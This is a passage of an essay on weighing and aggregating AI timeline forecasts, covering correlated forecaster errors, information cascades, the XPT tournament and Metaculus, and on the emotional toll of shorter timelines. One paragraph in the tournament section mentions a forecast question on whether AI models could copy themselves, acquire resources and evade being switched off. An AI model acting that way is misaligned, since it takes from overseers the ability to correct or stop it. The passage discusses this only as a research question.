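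A simple average can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each moves to 60%, so their average is 60%. Someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. This is one reason the best methods in forecasting tournaments push the crowd's average away from 50%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the winning team in a contest run for US intelligence agencies did much better than a plain average. The team's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

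For timelines, it matters whether one averages dates or probabilities. If one friend is sure of 2028 and another is sure of 2050, the average date is 2039, a year that both of them rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives 2028 and 2050 a 50% chance each, which much better describes what someone who trusts them equally should expect.

### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers mostly discuss deference using simpler cases. In David Christensen's 2007 example, friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates in his head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Before doing the sum, each would have said that if they disagreed, the other was equally likely to be right. Adam Elga defended a general version of this idea, called the equal weight view, in the same year.

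Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one person says 20% while the other says 80%. If they give both forecasts equal weight, they both move to 50%, even though the first person had judged the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks that person should move less. This seems right from the outside, but it is little help to the two people involved, because the one who reasoned badly may feel just as sure that he reasoned well.

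Elga himself noticed that real disputes are rarely as self-contained as a disagreement over a restaurant bill. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about both AI timelines and what benchmark scores mean for real work. If Kokotajlo thinks Erdil is wrong about the things that determine the date, he has little reason to treat Erdil as an equal on the date. Erdil can reason the same way about Kokotajlo. Unfortunately, a crank can also use this reasoning to dismiss any expert.

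A reader with no developed view of their own has little basis for discounting other people's forecasts. If they trust Kokotajlo's figure of over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 as much as Erdil's 20%, and know nothing else, their own probability should be roughly 35%.

### Ten people who read the same report

The advantage of a crowd depends on its members making different mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

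σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. The crowd is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten people whose errors correlate at 0.8, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Forecasters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

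If forecasters are equally accurate individually but their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 1,000 of their forecasts is hardly more accurate than averaging 10. Averaging just two forecasts with unrelated errors would be more accurate than averaging all 1,000.

Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but in November 2026 it must have been high. Most of those who revised their forecasts had read METR's report, and outsiders could not examine the evidence Anthropic had redacted. If METR was wrong about how much of the speedup came from AI, all of their forecasts included that mistake.

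Clara, the invented forecaster who went from 20% to 50% after a company's report, can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten friends tell her that they read the report and also went from 20% to 50%. She might feel that each friend's reaction adds a little, even though she would never count it as another report. If she gives each reaction a likelihood ratio of just 1.2, she ends up at 86%, with no more information than she had at 50%.

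She can avoid this by dividing out whatever she and a friend have in common:

combined odds = her odds × the friend's odds / the odds based on what they share

If the friend is also at 50%, the combined odds are 1 × 1 / 1, and Clara stays at 50%. If a friend who works in a lab is at 60% because of something he saw there, his odds are 1.5, so Clara should go to 60% too. In practice, she has to ask people how they got their numbers before she can do this calculation, and their answers are usually more informative than the numbers.

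People who read the same report and disagree with its conclusion can be especially useful. Tadepalli had no private data, but his objection about experimental compute gave other readers something to check. They learned much less from a tenth person who found the report convincing.

### Forecasts made out of other forecasts

When people with independent evidence copy each other, most of that evidence can be lost. Economists call this an information cascade, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced it with students in an experiment published in 1997. An urn contained either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. The students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which mix they thought the urn held.

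Suppose the first two people draw red and say "mostly red", and the third draws blue. The two earlier draws give odds of 4 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, and her own halves them to 2 to 1, so she also says "mostly red". She has reasoned correctly, but the fourth person learns nothing from her answer, because she would have given it whatever she drew. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was. There is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two draws are both misleading, in which case a thousand people can agree on the wrong urn based on only two draws.

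Published probabilities carry more information than a choice between two urns, so a cascade in forecasting is usually only partial. Suppose four people forecast in turn, and their own-reasoning forecasts are 60%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Each publishes an all-things-considered forecast, halfway between their own number and the average of those already published. The first publishes 60%, the second 40%, the third 35% and the fourth 32.5%. A newcomer who averages these gets about 42%, while the average of the own-reasoning forecasts is 30%. The first person's forecast gets about 55% of the weight instead of 25%, only because it was published first. The group also appears to be converging, although three of its four members reached 20% by their own reasoning.

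Some people publish the forecast they reached through their own reasoning to prevent this. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that a person can act on a forecast adjusted for other people's views while keeping their own estimate intact, so that others don't "double-update" on it. However, readers may assume that the published figure is the one its author acts on. Publishing both figures with labels avoids both problems.

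Even a forecast that someone sincerely bases on their own reasoning reflects other people's influence, since most of the arguments anyone knows came from someone else. In Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate about AGI, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski says his median time to superintelligence is decades after he talks with Tsvi or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years after he talks with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. His timelines have become shorter on average, but for several years they have depended heavily on whom he talked to last.

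If Demski learns a new argument each time, some movement is justified. But he knows roughly what Kokotajlo thinks before they talk, so his forecast should already include most of the effect. Suppose his probability of superintelligence within ten years moves between 30% and 60% each time he changes company. The squares of three such moves add up to 0.27. Someone who updates correctly can expect a total of at most 0.25, and that much only when starting from 50%. He would do better to stay between the two figures until one side tells him something he couldn't have predicted.

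Demski responded by arguing in writing to see whether his current view survived. He had thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around the human level. Tsvi answered that AI learns mostly from data that humans produced, so a stop near that level would make sense. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it. He still expected progress to continue, because the companies had already changed their training methods twice when the old ones were reaching their limits. Averaging their two medians would have hidden these arguments.

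### The tournament that tried to bring experts together

The restaurant friends can check their answers with a calculator. The Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreements that can't be checked this way in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

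Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the forecasting tournament, describes its four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to explain them. Together they wrote around five million words.

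Nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations and used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Predicting colleagues' views is only a proxy for being right, and a tight social group may be good at it for other reasons. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters.

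After four months, the two groups still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date for "advanced AI" of 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. "Advanced AI" here means a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as a machine. During the tournament, the spread of the forecast dates shrank by 38% among superforecasters but grew by 35% among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two of them could have caused the increase.

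The answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Yet about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. They gave a 3.8% chance that AI would push the world economy's growth above 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance of growth that fast, from any cause, by 2100. The second forecast covers every case in the first and should be at least as high, so at least some of them gave inconsistent forecasts. Anyone who defers to figures like these should not take them too literally.

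Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that ideal Bayesians would have revised their forecasts more than the participants did. They think participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts won't be tested soon. To support this, they point to their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

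Participants offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed no one with real expertise in machine learning. A participant on the other side thought the worried camp had a shallow grasp of the subject. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime.

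The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). If people who found the arguments unconvincing were less likely to sign up or more likely to leave, the experts' median is a weaker guide to what experts in general think.

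More discussion did not close the gap. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it in April and May 2023. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and came to understand each other's arguments well. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the matter. The groups were about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to the best question to narrow the gap by about one point.

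For example, one question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If so, the sceptics would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought there was only a 1% chance of METR or a similar body reaching that conclusion, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

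Much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group was about how soon the danger from AI would come. Their long-run forecasts were more alike than one might expect. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance of a terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

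### Did the near-term results pick a winner?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which might have provided a neutral way to judge whose forecasts deserve more weight, something Kokotajlo and Erdil lack. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risk.

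Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

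These four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of about 65. Treating the results as one event, to which the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, favours the experts by a factor of 2.5. The right factor is probably between these, and closer to 2.5. This is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, but it is little evidence about whether AI will be dangerous, on which the two groups disagreed more.

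The results also support averaging. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

Alexander wrote his essay before these results were available, and found the tournament hard to dismiss. He had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%, and thought he should move towards the experts to be consistent, since he wishes that people who reject vaccines would defer to experts. But when he read McCluskey's account of the arguments, he recognised objections he already considered weak. He settled on 20% to 25%, roughly a third of the way to the experts' 3%. He admits that he chose the size of the step by feel, but his method seems sensible, because a disagreement should count for more when the other side might know something new, and for less once one has heard their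 reasons and can answer them.

### Did social pressure keep Open Philanthropy's timelines long?

Cascades are harder to detect inside an organisation, where people also have careers to think about. Open Philanthropy was for years the largest funder of AI safety work, and Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 came from her research there. Critics suspect that social pressure helped keep the organisation's timelines that long. This is plausible, because a forecast of 2050 sounded more respectable in 2020 than one of 2030, and people who hoped for grants had little to gain by telling the funder that its date was decades too late.

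The other side can point to a simpler cause for Cotra's error. Her growth rate was far too low, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, and correcting it removes most of the error. She also publicly moved her median a decade earlier within two years, while still working there. And 2050 was not a late forecast at the time. The AI researcher surveys Hadshar lists have medians between 2060 and 2068, though for a more demanding milestone.

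These explanations are compatible. If the model had given 2025, colleagues would probably have checked every input for a mistake, but 2050 gave them no reason to be alarmed. Pressure could have affected the forecast in this way without anybody stating a number they didn't believe. Private forecasts from 2020 with much earlier dates than the published ones would be good evidence that people had misrepresented their views.

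The quarrel is partly about who has earned the right to criticise. Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's approach in 2021 and has been scathing about people who believed in a 2050 date. He says he never offered a rival date, but his opponents reply that he implied one, for instance by betting the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030. If AI that can destroy humanity arrives only in the 2040s, Cotra's date will have been closer than 2030. They also think she deserves some credit for resisting earlier forecasts, if those prove too early.

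### Whose numbers to use in late 2026

The main sources of consensus give very different dates, partly because they use different milestones and partly because some are out of date.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI, if most of the panel ever agrees it exists | Median 2050 | Spring 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | Spring 2026 |
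| Metaculus | "General AI", defined by a set of tests | Median November 2030 | July 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI, with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

Only the last of these takes METR's report into account. An old forecast doesn't show what the forecaster thinks of newer evidence, so a reader who wants to defer to the panel should guess what its members would say now. Their medians would probably be earlier, though perhaps not by much, since many of them doubt that automating AI research would quickly automate everything else.

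The panel's strength is its variety. Its economists and industry specialists are less likely to share the mistakes of people who all read the same AI blogs. Its superforecasters have excellent records, but mostly on questions that were settled within a year, and in both the XPT and Todd's comparison they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. A reader might reasonably trust them more on how slowly institutions change than on what the next models will be able to do.

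Metaculus is a forecasting website that anybody can join, and it updates its figures continuously. One of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, covers a milestone easier than superintelligence. In July 2026 it had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of September 2027, with the middle half of their probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The crowd's record is mixed. The Decoder reported that the crowd's median for this milestone had once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, but January 2026 passed without the question being settled. In December 2024 the median was December 2026, so it slipped by nine months over the next 19 months.

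The forecast for the harder milestone has been steadier. In February 2025 the median on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and by July 2026 it had moved back seven months, to November 2030. That is about what one would expect after 17 months with neither AGI nor a great surprise. Kokotajlo moved his date by well over a year in each direction during the same period. Two readings can't show how the median moved between them, but individual enthusiasms and disappointments tend to cancel out in a large group.

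Forecasters' errors cancel out less well if the whole group leans the same way. In summer 2022, Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 9%. Alexander suggests the gap arose because Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about such risks.

Biased forecasters lose more in markets that use real money, but these markets work less well for distant events. At an interest rate of 5%, a contract that pays a dollar at the end of 2031 is worth only 78 cents in December 2026, even to someone who is certain it will pay. Unless the market pays interest, the low price will look like doubt about the event, and traders who expect money to be useless by the payout date won't correct it. Markets are therefore more useful for nearer questions, such as which company will have the best model in six months.

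Company leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, and Todd reckons they have been only a little too optimistic, but they also have something to sell. In February 2025 Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a nation of geniuses might come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If he would have written this whatever he had seen, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. His record suggests that his forecasts do depend on what he sees, but outsiders can learn more from specific claims that somebody else has checked, which is why METR's report was valuable.

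*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes new forecasting systems that have a model such as Claude or ChatGPT do lengthy research before it gives a probability. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another founder said that his was beating the stock market by 25%. Trends had long suggested that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and Alexander thinks that overtaking them should produce profits like these.

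He asked two systems how likely it is that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. One took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. The other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two systems may use similar models trained on similar texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

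The first system's explanation is also relevant to timelines, because it described the goal as extraordinarily difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". If someone gives AI that outperforms top scientists a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and gives such AI a one in three chance of halving colds by 2040, that route alone makes the probability about 17%. Either the system's forecast reflects a low probability that such AI will arrive in time, or it mostly leaves the possibility out. These systems have earned their profits on questions that are settled within months, in a world that still works much as it did when people wrote the texts the systems were trained on. They have no more of a track record than anyone else in predicting when that will change.

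## Why does a change in the number affect people so strongly?

A person can accept a forecast for years before it frightens them. By 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been thinking about AI risk for more than five years and expected language models to keep improving fast, but part of him was still surprised when he tried that year's new models. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he attributes his surprise to a gap between his stated belief and his gut belief, meaning how likely something feels, as shown by his emotions and habits.

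One of Carlsmith's examples has nothing to do with danger. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith nodded. Some months later, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated world and held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw it, he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation himself. But he would already have thought he was very likely to see something like it eventually, so the paper gave him almost no new evidence.

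He compares this to soldiers who sign up knowing that trenches are unpleasant, and to a patient who always knew she would die and then sees the scans. He quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

A lagging gut belief can also distort the forecast. Carlsmith, writing when GPT-4 was new, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Before its release, this person puts the chance of doom at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is scary smart, and they raise their estimate to 50%. If they had foreseen that reaction and trusted it, they would have said 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, from the start.

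Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. Together these imply that if people did build it, humanity would have about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel 92% safe, and he decided that 5% was too low. He advises others to imagine this situation ahead of time, so that progress they already expect doesn't change their estimate or their mood very much.

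The advice depends on whether the later fear deserves trust. Carlsmith grants that someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. He trusts his future self more on AI because his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. Fear seems to be useful evidence only when it responds to something the earlier estimate left out.

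Someone who reasons well can also grow somewhat more worried over time. In an example from Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when the sign fails to appear. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe should expect to grow more worried in the same way, but only by a little. If their estimate of the risk jumps to 50% at the equivalent of the one-mile mark, their earlier estimate did not reflect what they believed.

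### The cost of feeling it early

*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a reply to Carlsmith by a student called Nathan. About six months earlier, Nathan had begun to feel on a gut level that he would die one day and that AI might be the cause. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, deferred his exams and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He also cared less about helping others and more about saving himself. The experience led him to examine his beliefs about AI more closely, and he thinks his opinions on AI safety improved somewhat but his reasoning in general became worse.

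Nathan gives several reasons why his experience may not generalise. He has a history of obsessive rumination, he had other difficulties at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling this one. He also began thinking about his own ordinary death in the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much of the harm came from his thoughts about AI. But a commenter knew of other people whose mental health had suffered badly after they took pessimistic beliefs about AI to heart.

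Carlsmith answered that handling one's feelings well is a different problem from believing the right things, and his essay had already warned that making doom vivid isn't always productive. The two disagree less than it first seems. To get from 18% to 42%, a person has to ask what they would say if the model were in front of them, which doesn't require lying awake. Carlsmith could fairly reply that someone who has never pictured superintelligence may not know what they would say, but they can picture it for an afternoon, write down the new number and stop. *feelings about the end of the world*, written by a parent, gives a similar rule that people who would go blind staring at the sun should use instruments to measure its brightness.

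### Why feelings don't follow the percentage

Psychologists have studied the gap between how people judge a risk and how they feel about it for decades, mostly with electric shocks and small sums of money. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that people assess a risk and react to it emotionally through partly separate processes. The emotional reaction depends on how vividly they can picture the outcome and how soon it will come, and only weakly on its probability. Their evidence included experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. People's bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made little difference unless it was zero.

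They also described a study in which students could earn a dollar by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the day came. None of the students who had refused changed their minds. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the common experience that a distant commitment feels easier than an imminent one.

In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee measured the weak response to probability directly by asking students what they would pay to avoid either a possible $20 loss or a possible electric shock that was painful but not dangerous.

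| Outcome to avoid | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay only $3 more to avoid an electric shock when the risk was 99 times as large. In another experiment, 70% of students preferred $50 in cash to meeting and kissing their favourite film star. When students had only a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, 65% preferred the kiss. The choices were hypothetical, and Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that emotion may not be the cause. People find it awkward to put a price on anything that isn't money, which may be why their prices change so little with probability.

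If the finding does apply to AI, people should react most strongly when superintelligence goes from seeming impossible to seeming possible, and a move from 20% to 50% should add little. But many of the people who were upset in November 2026 had taken superintelligence seriously for years, so nearness explains their reaction better. "In 2027" falls within a current lease or pregnancy, whereas "by 2040" brings no particular day to mind. The METR report also gave people a named company and its staff to think about instead of a general trend.

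*feelings about the end of the world* gives an example of how much it matters whether someone can picture a risk. Its author was very upset to learn that a friend's spouse had a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal. She then realized she was not at all confident that humanity had a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI. The smaller risk had upset her because she could imagine losing the person who faced it.

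### Not knowing, and having no button to press

Uncertainty is itself stressful. In a 2016 study, Archy de Berker and colleagues had 45 people guess whether a snake was hiding under each of a series of rocks on a screen. Each time there was a snake, the participants got a painful shock on the hand. They reported the most stress, sweated the most and had the widest pupils when the chance of a snake was close to 50%, and were less stressed when a shock was certain.

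If the snake result applied to Clara, her move from 20% to 50% would be the most stressful step, and a rise to 80% might even calm her. The comparison is weak because the people in the experiment learned the answer within seconds and knew they would survive it. The older countdown experiments also found a much weaker effect of probability on arousal than de Berker did. But stress did not rise in proportion to the risk in either case.

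People differ in how well they tolerate not knowing. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure what they call intolerance of uncertainty, and people who score high tend to worry more, especially those with generalised anxiety disorder. A timeline spread over several decades, like Lifland's in December 2025, is hard on these people because it gives them no date to prepare for.

Lack of control makes stress worse. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work through bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop it, though the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to. Those who didn't press it heard the same noise as the people without a button, but afterwards they kept trying longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

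Most people who follow AI have no control over how it develops. In *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*, nonplus (2026) illustrates this with a man in a boat trying to push a tanker with a stick. A shorter timeline also takes away some of the control people thought they had, because it leaves fewer years to change policy or finish research. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, jefftk (2026) is frightened partly because he thinks there may be very little time left to influence the future. He compares the public to passengers strapped into an aeroplane that is still under construction and already accelerating towards a canyon.

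### Grieving for something that is still there

Some of the distress is closer to grief than to fear. The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described anticipatory grief in 1944. In one of his cases, a soldier's wife had mourned her husband so thoroughly while he was away that when he came home she no longer loved him and asked for a divorce.

*Elegy for What's Left of the Normal* (Jiao, 2026) describes a gentler reaction. Jiao, a student in Chicago, often mourns a normal life that hasn't ended yet, and compares this to the weeks before moving abroad, when one starts to notice the little jokes in a friendship. Jiao feels this without dread and reports living more fully because of it.

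Research on people caring for a dying relative suggests that grieving early doesn't reduce grief later, which weakens one possible argument for Carlsmith's advice. A 2016 review by Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen and colleagues found that carers who grieved heavily before the death tended to do worse after it, as did those who felt unprepared. This doesn't prove that early grief does harm, because the same people may grieve hard at both times. But it suggests that preparing for a loss differs from mourning it, and that only preparing is likely to help. Carers also know that the death is coming, whereas someone who grieves over AI may be mourning a loss that never happens.

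None of these experiments or clinical studies involved AI forecasts. They make it plausible that nearness, uncertainty and helplessness explain much of the reaction, but nobody has shown how much each contributes.

### What a few years can change

Some of the feeling is proportionate, because a shift of a few years can greatly change a person's life. Suppose a 35-year-old expects to live to 80 and thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. If it comes in twenty years, she loses an average of 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 years of life. If it comes in two years, she loses an average of 0.1 × 43, or 4.3 years. The chance that AI kills her is nearly the same in both cases, but she loses almost two more years on average if it comes earlier. She may also think a rushed arrival is more dangerous, which would add to the loss.

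People may also gain from superintelligence. In *feelings about the end of the world*, a mother writes that a friend told her AI would probably lengthen her son's life on average, because it could extend it so much if things went well. She found this surprisingly reassuring. She adds that for the parent of a child with cancer, the hope of rapid medical breakthroughs could easily outweigh everything else, which would make an earlier date good news.

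How much people feel they are losing depends on what they expected. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* was written by a man who had believed that science might defeat ageing in time for him and the people he loves to live for thousands of years, and who spoke of that hope at his wedding in 2015. For him, dying of AI in middle age would mean losing thousands of years of life.

For parents, a change of date can move superintelligence from a child's adult life into early childhood. A baby born in December 2026 will turn 18 at the end of 2044. With a median of 2050, the child will probably be an adult when superintelligence arrives, but with a median of 2030 it probably arrives around the time the child starts school. Another person in *feelings about the end of the world* finds ordinary decisions hard because they can no longer easily picture the stages of raising a child. nonplus wants children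 and grieves that they may never know the world as he has known it.

Career choices depend on the whole spread of a timeline. Ada and Ben have the same median, but they could reasonably make opposite choices about a two-year course that starts in January 2027. Ada thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive before the course ends, while Ben thinks the chance is over 40% because he puts so much of his probability on 2027.

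People value a skill for more than the salary it earns. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, the computer scientist Omer Reingold (2026) writes that mathematicians have mostly stopped denying that AI can do real mathematics and are now going through some mixture of anger, bargaining and depression. Many of the people he addresses have tenure, so their pay is fairly safe, but they have lost the sense that society needs them to prove theorems. He tells senior colleagues to "snap out of it" because they owe younger ones leadership, but says junior mathematicians have every right to take their time. He also admits to awe and excitement, and says he would love to understand the proofs of some conjectures, whoever finds them.

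Their grief is mostly a reaction to what AI has already done. A forecast extends the same loss to people whose skills still seem safe. When an archaeologist joked that she dreamed of having her notebook on display in a hundred years, Jiao's first thought was that the profession would no longer exist by then.

### What people wrote

After METR published its report, people posted that the results made them feel physically ill, as Tadepalli noted later that month. Some of the people who reacted had only recently begun to take the subject seriously. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the writer Rutger Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing with critics who called AI a con and thinking that young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. He published the piece the day after the AI Futures Project released its new forecasts.

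Others describe several feelings at once. nonplus moves between helplessness, rage, grief and gratitude for things like crisp sheets and the smell of onions in a pan, and ends determined to make a serious effort anyway. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, is angry about how people treat AI models. But she rejects the idea that everything is lost if superintelligence arrives without the kind of alignment researchers wanted, and thinks humans might still flourish alongside it.

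Many people feel very little about the risk most of the time. *feelings about the end of the world* describes a friend who compares his life to crossing a high glass bridge. He usually looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down the vertigo is overwhelming. Other people think about the risk only intellectually, which the author doesn't find surprising, since it is hard to react to something nobody has experienced.

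Forecasts can also move later. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people reconsider their fears if the world still looked normal by then. In a 2025 discussion of the post, a commenter who had evidently co-written *AI 2027* said that longer timelines had been "really nice, psychologically". The commenter's median had moved later by only about a year, to the end of 2028. Someone who had just moved from 2050 to 2028 would probably have found the same date horrifying. Mood seems to depend on the direction of the last revision at least as much as on the date itself.

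All of this evidence comes from people who chose to write about their reactions, mostly on forums where many readers already worry about AI. People who read the METR report and were unmoved had little reason to post about it. Other events in the writers' lives may also have influenced their reactions. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) announced in mid-November that he was abandoning an aim he had held for 25 years. He was also recovering from his fourth concussion and had taken on a larger role at work, so the new forecasts may not fully explain his decision.

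### How common is the fear?

Surveys reach people who don't write essays, but the best-known ones are from 2025, so they can't show reactions to November 2026. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults that August, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Fewer Americans, about four in ten in YouGov's polls that year, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

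In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Of the experiments here, these come closest to testing how people respond to claims about superintelligence. But they measured opinions about risk, not mood or sleep, and the participants read about a danger without revising a timeline.

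Being "somewhat concerned" in a poll is also much milder than being unwell. In a 2024 questionnaire study by Alkhalifah and colleagues, 96% of 300 participants in Saudi Arabia reported a fear of death in connection with AI. That is so far above the polls' figures that it probably reflects how the researchers worded the questions or recruited participants. The study also had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how many people AI has made ill.

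The better evidence on lasting health effects comes from studies of older fears, such as losing a job. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck combined studies that followed workers over time. Workers who felt their jobs were insecure had 1.29 times the odds of later depressive symptoms compared with those who felt secure. If 10% of workers who felt secure developed such symptoms, about 12.5% of those who felt insecure would.

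Nuclear war is the closest comparison to extinction. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues questioned about 1,500 Finnish teenagers in 1990 and reached just under half of them again five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder. With the same 10% baseline, their risk would be about 18%. Anxious teenagers are more likely to fear nuclear war, so the fear may have been an early sign of a disorder as much as a cause.

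These results don't show that fear of extinction harms people more than fear of losing a job, because the ages, countries and measures were all different. The two fears also differ in that a worker can retrain, save or join a union to protect their own income, but an individual has no comparable way to protect themselves from extinction.

### Living with the number

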